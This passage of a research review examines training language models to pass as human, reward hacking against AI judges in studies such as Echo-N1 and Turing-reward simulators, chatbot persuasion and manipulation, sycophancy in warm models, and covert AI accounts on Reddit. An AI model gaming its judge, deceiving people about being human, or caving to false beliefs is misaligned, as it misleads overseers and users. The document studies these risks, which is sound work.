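The improvement over the untrained model is also less certain than the eight-point gap suggests, because much of both models' success came from beating GPT-4o-mini. From the totals, 108 of the comparisons must have been between the trained and untrained versions. Hasan and colleagues don't report those results separately, but the versions' Elo ratings, 1557 and 1519, imply that the trained one would win about 55 per cent of the time. A difference that small in 108 comparisons could easily be luck. The training probably helped, but the effect looks modest.

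When asked afterwards how they had decided, 22 of 55 participants mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality. These are similar to the traits with the largest weights, so the score seems to capture something people respond to.

### A reward with a ceiling

HAL's training favours the higher-scoring of two conversations, even if both already seem completely human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead compare the model with a real person, which gives training a natural stopping point. They wanted to build user simulators, models that play the user so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people.

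Their judge, a large language model, reads a user's past messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages. The user really wrote one, and the model in training wrote the other. The judge marks both on whether they respond to the right point, whether their aim suits the user and whether the style matches, then deducts penalties for faults such as sounding like an assistant. The difference between the two marks becomes a rating *s* from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 means that the judge is sure which message is the user's, 4 means that it can't tell, and 7 means that it is sure the model's message is the real one. The Turing reward is

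*r* = (min{*s*, 5} − 1) / 6

For *s* = 4 this gives 3/6, or 0.5. For *s* = 5 it gives 4/6, or about 0.67. For *s* = 7 the cap replaces 7 with 5, so the reward is again about 0.67 instead of 1.

In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the chatbot explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user's real next message was "is it safe to drink the rain". The model's version was "What is the water cycle?" The judge assessed this as a perfectly logical reply but rated it 3, for a reward of 0.33, mainly on the mistaken grounds that this user always typed in lower case and often left out question marks. Five of the user's seven earlier messages began with a capital and six ended with a question mark, so the model lost marks for writing much as the user usually did.

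The cap is there because a model's message can't be more like a person's writing than what the person wrote. A 7 therefore means either that the user wrote something untypical or that the model is exploiting a weakness in the judge. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of reward hacking happened in their early experiments.

The cap also favours consistent behaviour over tricks that work only some of the time. Without the cap, a model with a trick that scores 7 half the time and 1 otherwise would get an average reward of 0.5, the same as a model that the judge can never tell from the user. With the cap, its average falls to 0.33, so the reliable model does better. The cap is still one point too high for strict indistinguishability, because a 5 is rewarded more than a 4, so a model can gain a little by seeming slightly more human than the user.

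The model first learnt from real users' messages. It then wrote four candidate messages for each conversation, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the four ratings were 2, 4, 5 and 7, the rewards would be 0.17, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67, with an average of 0.5. Training would therefore reinforce the candidates rated 5 and 7 equally.

Besides the cap, another protection was a penalty that lowered the reward if a message was much longer or shorter than the real one. The judge's instructions also list specific faults, including stacked rhetorical questions, too many dashes and phrases such as "the real issue is". Some of these were probably tricks that earlier versions of the model had picked up, and the list can only cover tricks that somebody has already noticed.

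### Past the point of parity

To test the results on people, Wang and colleagues recruited 360 participants, who read a user's past messages and chose which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's reply over the real one. Each figure comes from 600 judgments, with a margin of error of four to six points:

| Training | Chats with an AI | Reddit discussions |
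|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Plus a reward for saying what the user said | 50% | 52% |
| Plus the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the Turing reward brought the model to parity with real users, as did the rival reward, which scored the model on how well it matched the content of the user's message. In chats, participants already couldn't tell the model from real users before training with either reward. After training with the Turing reward, they significantly preferred the model's replies to the real ones.

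Wang and colleagues treat the 57 per cent as a success, and it was significantly higher than the other two methods' scores. But their stated aim was indistinguishability, which would mean a score of 50 per cent, so the model overshot. This may be because a rating of 5 earns a higher reward than a 4, or because human readers have different expectations from the judge. Either way, the extra seven points must come from matching readers' expectations better than the real users do, as GPT-4.5 did in the live games.

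The researchers scored the finished models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had taken no part in training. This gave some protection against a model that had only learned to fool its own judge. Claude also rated the model trained with the Turing reward as the most human-like. That model's replies matched the content of users' real messages about as well as those of the model trained specifically for that, so in this case it didn't have to sacrifice content to seem human.

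### When the score rises and the text gets strange

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had more trouble in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a companion chatbot from Qwen3-32B with one reward for empathy and another for human-likeness. The human-likeness reward was 1 if a judge thought the reply was more likely to be human than machine-made, and 0 otherwise.

Their first judges were leading general-purpose models with instructions on how to spot AI text. During training the reward kept rising, but the chatbot was producing strange text that no person would have mistaken for human writing. The researchers collected examples and used them to test several judges, including two that they trained themselves:

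| Judge | Correct on ordinary test | Correct on the strange text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Own judge, sees only the reply | 91% | 91% |
| Own judge, sees the whole conversation | 89% | 31% |

The judge that saw only the reply did best on both tests and recognised nearly all the text that had fooled the others. But when Zhang and colleagues used it in training, severe reward hacking returned in a new form, in which the chatbot's replies sounded natural but no longer made sense in context. A reply like "haha no way, I'm starving" sounds human by itself, even if the user has just described a bereavement, and this judge never saw the user's messages. The only judge they could use was the one that read the whole conversation, although it missed more than two thirds of the earlier strange text.

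A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of its reliability as a reward. The test includes only the errors that earlier models' replies happened to trigger, while training against the judge pushes a model towards replies that trigger new ones. A judge that misclassifies about 9 per cent of ordinary replies may misclassify nearly all the replies of a model trained for thousands of steps to fool it.

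The empathy reward had the same problem. One candidate judge, which gave each reply a numerical score, picked the better of two replies 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the judge that the researchers chose. But the first judge tended to score long replies higher, and during training the chatbot's answers grew until they reached the maximum length. Better replies in the judge's own training data had usually been longer, but length stopped being a sign of quality once the chatbot was trained to maximise the judge's score. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the numerical score with a yes or no also delayed it.

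### Imitating a better model

Training a model to be indistinguishable from a target can improve its accuracy if the target is good at the task. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) studies the generalised Turing test, in which one model tries to pass for another. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers a question, and a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classifies the answer as its own or not. The student's reward is log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the teacher classifies the answer as its own. The student never sees a correct answer or any of the teacher's answers.

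The student still got better at all four kinds of task, by between 5 and 13 percentage points on questions it hadn't seen in training. This table gives its accuracy, along with the best result from three methods that did use correct answers, the teacher's answers or its opinion of what was correct:

| Task | Before | Passing as DeepSeek | Passing as GPT-5 Mini | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
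| Common-sense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Python programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 61.6% |

The likely reason is that the teacher was usually right and the student often wasn't, so a wrong answer was a sign that the student had written it. To check this, the researchers made correct answers wrong with the smallest possible change, such as altering the final number in a mathematics problem. On average this cut *p* to about a twelfth in mathematics, a much larger effect than adding an irrelevant heading. The altered number also contradicted the working above it, so the contradiction may have caused the drop, not the error itself. But the reward also reflected partial success. When two programs both failed their tests, the one that passed more of the individual checks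 usually got the higher reward.

The 33.1 per cent in the table reflects reward hacking or something very close to it. With GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, the share of mathematics answers that it labelled as its own rose from 84.9 to 88.0 per cent during training, while the student's accuracy fell by more than 22 points. The student had begun writing its final answers in a typesetting notation that the marking program rejects, so its arithmetic may have been better than the result suggests. The teacher did not mark answers down for this format, so the reward did not discourage it. This was a single run, and the other three tasks with the same teacher went well.

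In the DeepSeek runs on database queries, the student made fewer mistakes as training went on, but the mistakes it still made became more convincing. The teacher's average probability of claiming a wrong answer rose from 0.36–0.40 in the first pass through the training questions to 0.47–0.49 in the second. For correct answers, it stayed near 0.95.

This kind of reward makes a model more like its target, whether the target is better or worse than the model. A weak model has to get more answers right to imitate a strong one, but a strong model may have to get some wrong to imitate a person. Turing foresaw this when he described a machine that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The gains in this experiment therefore don't suggest that training a model to pass for human would make it more accurate.

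### Accuracy and honesty

Of the three projects that trained models to seem human, only Echo-N1 came with before-and-after tests of general ability. Its training had two stages, first on example conversations and then on the rewards:

| Test | Original model | After examples | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness in role-play | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Following instructions | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
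| General knowledge in Chinese | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Memory and common sense in conversation | 45.5 | 29.1 | 34.5 |

The last row shows the only large loss, which came before the human-likeness reward was used. Zhang and colleagues blame the example conversations, which contained a lot of role-play and few of the companion chats they wanted. Training with the rewards then recovered about a third of the loss. The published scores on this test are all multiples of 1/55, so it probably had 55 questions. The overall fall would then be from 25 correct answers to 19, which is weak evidence of lasting damage.

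Hasan and colleagues tested only emotional intelligence, which improved in some of the smaller models after HAL training and changed little in the larger ones. They acknowledge that their tests leave out safety and many other abilities. Wang and colleagues measured how well their simulator matched its users but not whether its text was true, which is reasonable for a model that plays a user. They were more worried about impersonation, because a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person could send convincing messages in that person's name. They recommend marking text from such models so that software can detect it.

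None of the three measured honesty, and HAL's weights suggest that training on its score could make a model either more or less honest. The score rewards a witness for admitting ignorance instead of inventing details, but with a weight of only 0.12. Giving simple personal reasons for choices has nearly three times that weight, whether or not the reasons are true. Inventing reasons is harmless when a model plays a patient, but the habit could carry over to its explanations of its own decisions. The longer list of 32 traits included avoiding talk about being an AI, but the researchers dropped that trait, so the final score doesn't directly reward a model for hiding what it is.

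The effects of training a model to be taken for human would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask a model the same factual questions before and after the training, ask both versions to explain their answers, and ask each, with no persona assigned, whether it is human. Researchers have already compared models this way before and after training them to be warm, a quality that often goes with seeming human.

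## Does human-likeness make people, or models, easier to manipulate?

A chatbot trained to seem human might become better at influencing people. It might also become easier to influence, if it learns to give way in conversation as people often do. Researchers have tested how persuasive chatbots are on tens of thousands of people, but few of their experiments varied how human the chatbot seemed, and none appears to have used a model trained to pass a Turing test. The case for either effect therefore relies on experiments that each test only part of it.

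### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation gets round that process by deceiving them. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, give a fuller definition for machines that act only by producing text. They call a machine's message manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the machine, and if at least one of these things explains the response:

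- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- It left the person in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear.
- It put the person under pressure, because the machine would impose some cost for refusing.

"Benefit" here means a better score on whatever objective the developers trained the machine for, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a program can intend anything. Suppose a bank's chatbot earns a higher score each time a customer moves savings into shares. It persuades customers if they agree after it accurately sets out the fees and risks, but manipulates them if it wins them over by praising their boldness or suggesting that their friends would laugh at a savings account. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is very broad. It covers a frightening picture on a cigarette packet, which may help the smoker.

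By this definition, a model that learns from people's verdicts in a Turing test is learning to manipulate them in one narrow respect. The interrogator ends up with a false belief about what the witness is, and the resulting verdict raises the model's score. Kenton and colleagues warned that a badly designed reward could reinforce a model for manipulating the people who score it. The training projects described earlier mostly used other models as judges, so they misled few people. Changing someone's mind about immigration or getting them to hand over money also goes well beyond misleading them about who is typing.

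### How well chatbots persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people on the receiving end. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a hidden partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. This table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control, and how many more the AI moved it:

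| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This training didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

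Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The researchers offered the donors a new bonus after about four and a half months and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

These participants had signed up for a conversation and stayed in it, which people using a chatbot for something else may not do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

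Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot is closer to the manipulation people fear, because it hid its purpose, but it had only about a tenth of the effect. Its users may have heard few arguments, because it could argue only when the subject came up. Covert chatbots would face the same limit in practice, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, although the technology is available to every campaign.

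Neither team set out to vary human-likeness. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and participants in the eight-week study presumably knew they were using a chatbot. The main results therefore show how much a chatbot can influence people, but not whether seeming human helps. The same is true of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

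### Changing how human the persuader seems

A machine can influence people who know it is a machine. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers warned participants that they would be talking to an AI. The chatbots still shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. To test whether people would shift more if they thought they were talking to a person, an experimenter can keep the words the same and change what people believe about the sender.

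Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by either an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference, even though most participants believed it.

Live conversation gave a similar result. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model talked with 955 people and argued against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each of them held. The researchers told some people that the model was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that people changed their beliefs whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

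A human sender may even be at a disadvantage. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they thought the message came from an AI. They were also more willing to share counterarguments and less hostile to the other side. Perhaps people are more likely to suspect a human opponent than a machine of having an agenda.

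The labels that mention a human expert signal credentials as well as a human source. Credentials should give the human an advantage, so the absence of one counts against the idea that people defer to other people. But people also give machines some authority. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with medical training answered exam questions, read a model's analysis and then reconsidered their answers. In 59 per cent of the explanations that the researchers classified, participants deferred to the analysis because they saw the AI as a reliable or expert source, so a chatbot that passed for an ordinary person would lose that advantage.

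Other experiments change the chatbot's manner but not its identity. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 76 students talked to a chatbot for an animal charity. One version had an avatar, called itself Benji and said it had worked for the charity for two years. The other had no name or history. The students liked the chatbot less with these human touches and were no more willing to donate. This is weak evidence, because 82 per cent of them offered the full $10 they might win in a raffle, which left little room for an increase. The avatar was also a picture of a robot, so the students were unlikely to take Benji for a person.

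Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave a charity's chatbot eight personalities and tested them on 360 people in *The Bots of Persuasion*. The chatbot's overall personality didn't affect donations. Pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and seemed less trustworthy, yet people who talked to them tended to give more. If people gave more because they felt worse, that is much closer to manipulation than to persuasion, but a pessimistic chatbot isn't necessarily more human-like.

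Genç and colleagues also cite an earlier donation experiment by Shi and colleagues (not the team behind *IMPersona*), in which chatbots that people perceived as human received more donations. This supports the worry more directly than anything else here. However, experimenters can't assign what people believe about a chatbot, even when they control how it is labelled, and people who readily accept that a stranger is human may also be more willing to give the stranger money.

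Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a chatbot was more persuasive than debaters because it wrote so much so quickly. In one condition, they limited it to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55 and took 92 seconds to arrive instead of less than one. Participants rated the limited chatbot 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it moved their opinions by 4.2 points less and only tied with the coached debaters.

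This shows that an AI can seem more human while becoming less persuasive. It doesn't show that seeming human caused the drop, because the short replies also contained less information. Hasan and colleagues' training score rewarded brevity above all, so a developer who trained a model on it might well get a less persuasive model.

### Whether information does the persuading

These results suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying information, so how human they seem may hardly matter. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

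That is a correlation, and something else about long replies could explain part of it. But there is also experimental support. Vanguard reports that chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, summarises work by Costello and colleagues which found that factual content was the main reason chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories.

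Live conversation is another human-like feature that might persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more so. But Argyle (2025) reports that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader had much more effect than one generic message. Where conversation does help, the gain needn't come from seeming human, because conversation also gives a model more room for facts and a chance to answer objections.

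The reply is less comforting about manipulation in general, because making many claims isn't the same as giving good reasons. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who changes their mind because of a false claim has a faulty mental state in Kenton and colleagues' sense, even if the conversation felt factual.

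Speed could be a problem too. Someone who receives 300 words within a second of pressing "send" may not stop to question them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages left less opportunity for counterargument, which would be a way of bypassing deliberation. But they also note some evidence against this, since opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

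Information may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. A human-like manner might therefore help more with getting people to sign a petition than with changing their opinions. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the manner while keeping the facts the same.

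### Models that give way

Users can also change a model's answers without giving good reasons. Most of the models in Wu's choice-swapping experiment gave in to open social pressure, and BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports similar behaviour on climate change. UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established scientific facts when a user pushed back. Pushback alone is not evidence that a fact is wrong, so these models can be manipulated in the ordinary sense. To find out whether human-likeness makes this worse, researchers need to compare versions of the same model.

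The closest experiment is about warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm models the same questions on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, sometimes adding a remark about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

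In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and added that they thought he did. The original model answered that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model suggested looking into "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he escaped.

This table shows how many percentage points more often the warm models were wrong than the originals:

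| What the user's message contained | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made more mistakes even when users stated no false belief. This accounts for roughly 7 of the 11 extra percentage points of error when users did state one, so only the other 4 or so reflect a greater readiness to agree. According to the Oxford statement, warm chatbots made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, but this confuses percentages with percentage points. The increase in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 percentage points, a range above the overall average. On questions without a false belief, errors rose by an average of about 60 per cent in relative terms.

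Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible. When they trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the models were about as accurate as before or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. Telling a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Although the warm models had become more agreeable about facts, they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

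The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. A larger doubt is whether the result applies to models trained to pass for human. Warmth is only one part of human-likeness, and in a Turing test it can give a model away. Hasan and colleagues' score is higher for brief, slightly impatient replies, so a model trained on it could end up closer to the cold style, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. A companion chatbot like Echo-N1, trained for empathy as well as human-likeness, seems more likely to show the problem.

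A model could also become easier to manipulate by copying people more closely. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and suggest that models learn this from human conversations. GPT-4o also changed its attitude after writing an essay, much as people do, although the cause is disputed. If giving way is part of how people behave, a judge who rewards accurate imitation of people will reward it too.

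When a model gives in to a user, the user can also be worse off. The person who believed in Hitler's escape now has a friendly source that seems to agree. If the developer trains the model on users' approval, agreeing also raises the model's score, and the exchange meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation even though the user applied all the pressure.

### From passing to manipulation, link by link

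A model trained to pass could become more manipulative or more manipulable through several steps, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Link | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a judge's verdicts makes a model seem more human to people | Tested | Usually, but by modest amounts |
| People yield more to a message when they think a person sent it | Tested | No difference in two experiments; more openness to AI in another set |
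| A human-like manner persuades more when the content stays the same | Tested | No gain, in one small experiment |
| Learning to mislead a judge about being human spreads to misleading users about other things | Indirectly supported | Other kinds of narrow training have had broad side effects |
| Passing as human gets a machine into conversations that people would refuse a bot | Untested | None |
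| Training to pass makes a model warmer | Untested | One training score favours brevity and impatience |
| Warmth makes a model more likely to accept a user's false belief | Tested | Yes, in five models from 2024 |
| Copying people closely includes copying their readiness to give way | Indirectly supported | Models trained on human text show some similar habits |

Narrow training can have side effects that don't depend on people trusting humans more than machines. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on insecure computer code or bad advice went on to make illegal recommendations or express disturbing views on other subjects. Training a model to deny being a machine might similarly make it less honest about other things, or it might not, since a model can learn that it is playing a part. The projects that trained models to seem human didn't measure honesty, so their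 results can't show whether this happens.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary informational conversations with a model had no significant effect on people's political positions, but that the effect was large when the model was instructed to argue for one side. For now, the person who writes the instructions is probably a bigger source of risk than the model's human-like manner.

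Such a person might still want a model that can pass as human, because it could reach people who would never knowingly talk to a bot. In the eight-week study, the open conversation had by far the larger effect, but Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot can't force anyone to have one. An account that looks like a friendly stranger on a forum might have such conversations much more often. Seeming human would then let a machine influence more people without making any single argument more convincing.

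Impersonating someone the target knows could be even more powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues used strangers as persuaders, and they note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The best system in *IMPersona* often passed as someone the other person knew. If a message from such a system asks for money or a vote and works because the reader thinks a friend sent it, it is manipulative by Kenton and colleagues' definition, even if everything else in it is true. None of the persuasion experiments described here has tested this kind of impersonation.

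## Trust when people cannot tell who is human

A message that works because the reader thinks a friend sent it exploits the reader's trust that the sender is human, and specifically that friend. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a rash shows a different kind of trust. They know it is a machine and rely on its answers being correct. People also trust, usually without thinking about it, that most of the strangers they come across online are real, and they rely on this when they treat forty good reviews of a plumber as evidence of good work.

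People can lose one kind of trust and keep the others. A customer who learns that a helpful adviser was a bot may doubt that the next adviser is human but still follow the advice. Members of a forum may stop believing one another after a scandal about bots, even if none fooled them personally.

Turing tests measure mistakes about whether a partner is human, which reveals little about whether people rely on a machine's answers. But the results do help to estimate how far anyone can trust strangers. In Rathi and colleagues' live games, undergraduates recognised 71 per cent of the people and 60 per cent of the machines. Suppose a reader does equally well on a forum where a share *m* of the accounts are machines. The probability that an account really is human, if the reader judges it to be, is

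0.71(1 − *m*) / [0.71(1 − *m*) + 0.40*m*]

If 5 per cent of the accounts are machines, 97 per cent of those the reader judges to be human really are, hardly better than the 95 per cent the reader would get by believing everyone. If half are machines, the figure falls to 64 per cent. The share of machines therefore matters more than the reader's skill at spotting them. In both cases, the reader wrongly suspects 29 per cent of the real people.

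### Human-like design and reliance

Companies that make chatbots more human-like and critics who object to this often both assume that it will make people trust the chatbots more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food, and knew it was a chatbot.

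In the first experiment, 68 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as human-like and 75 per cent rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 22 per cent mentioned the speed of its replies. The rating scales may have prompted people to think about consciousness.

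The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability. In the human-like version, the chatbot had a name such as Alex, used slang and emojis, and varied how long it took to reply. Sociability meant how much warmth and empathy it showed and whether it asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants then played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake.

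Participants rated the version with both human-like features 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants didn't consider the human-like version any more competent, which may be why they didn't trust it more.

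The average could hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilians said they trusted the human-like chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted it less when it had the human-like presentation without the warmth. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are tentative and need follow-up. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also treat them as tentative, although they word their conclusion that the effects depend on culture more firmly.

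An experiment like this can show what a design change causes, but only in the situation it sets up. Nobody in these chats needed medical or financial advice, and entrusting points to a chatbot is different from trusting its advice on a dose of medicine. Unchanged trust is also not entirely reassuring, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. If users trust a warm model as much as the original, they will believe more false answers.

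It isn't clear that people want human-like chatbots in the first place. In the ten-country experiment, 76 per cent said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked instead at which of two replies people had chosen in five large collections of such choices. They scored each reply *s* by asking a small language model whether it sounded more like something a person or a thing would say:

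score(*s*) = log [P("He said *s*" or "She said *s*") / P("It said *s*")]

"Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. In all five collections, the replies that people preferred had slightly lower scores on average. The largest difference, about 4 per cent, was in a collection with many questions on contested issues. For greetings, though, people preferred a friendly "Hi!" to a cold demand for a query.

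Preferred replies could differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a model to sound less human-like and asked people to compare its replies with the original model's. Participants chose the less human-like reply for 40 per cent of 500 prompts and the original for 36 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Some found the less human-like replies more to the point. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" when it has no feelings.

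The two findings are compatible, because people can want a conversation that flows naturally and still be irritated by a machine that says "happy to help" before every answer. But a preference for one reply over another doesn't measure trust, and neither study tested what happens when people don't know they are talking to a machine.

### Companions that people know are machines

Surveys can cover far more people than experiments, and months of use instead of four minutes. They are good for measuring how common something is but poor at showing what caused it.

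In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Around 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of companion users in Australia rated their relationship with the AI as high in quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

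According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 per cent greater odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people, after adjustment for other factors. The relative increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if 25 per cent of the other young people reported high loneliness, 70 per cent greater odds would mean that about 36 per cent of the companion users did.

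The researchers warn that this correlation can't show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI makes them lonelier, or whether something else explains both. The participants also may not represent young people in general well. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that the survey ran online without random selection in 14 of the 16 countries. Only Kenya and South Africa had nationally representative samples.

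Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in the United States, asked about trust more directly. It found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with language models, then surveyed 1,000 of these users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Shimabukuro (2026), in a summary written with help from Claude, reports that 46 per cent trusted the advice they received completely or a lot, but only 31 per cent had that much trust in the privacy of their conversations. More than a third said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, which suggests that people can notice a chatbot's flattery and still use it for support.

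People's behaviour may not match what they say about trust. CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship* describes an American survey in which half of teenagers said they distrusted AI's advice, while 33 per cent had discussed serious matters with AI instead of with people. The two groups might not overlap at all, so we can't conclude from these figures that teenagers rely on advice they don't trust. A researcher would need each person's answers to both questions to check for overlap.

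Most of these users presumably know that their companion is a machine. The surveys are therefore evidence that people will confide in a machine without being fooled, and a Turing test can't measure that.

### Undisclosed accounts on a debate forum

Studying how people treat a hidden machine when they aren't looking for one requires deceiving them or examining someone else's deception. Researchers at the University of Zurich chose to deceive people by running AI accounts on r/changemyview for about four months in 2024 and 2025. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

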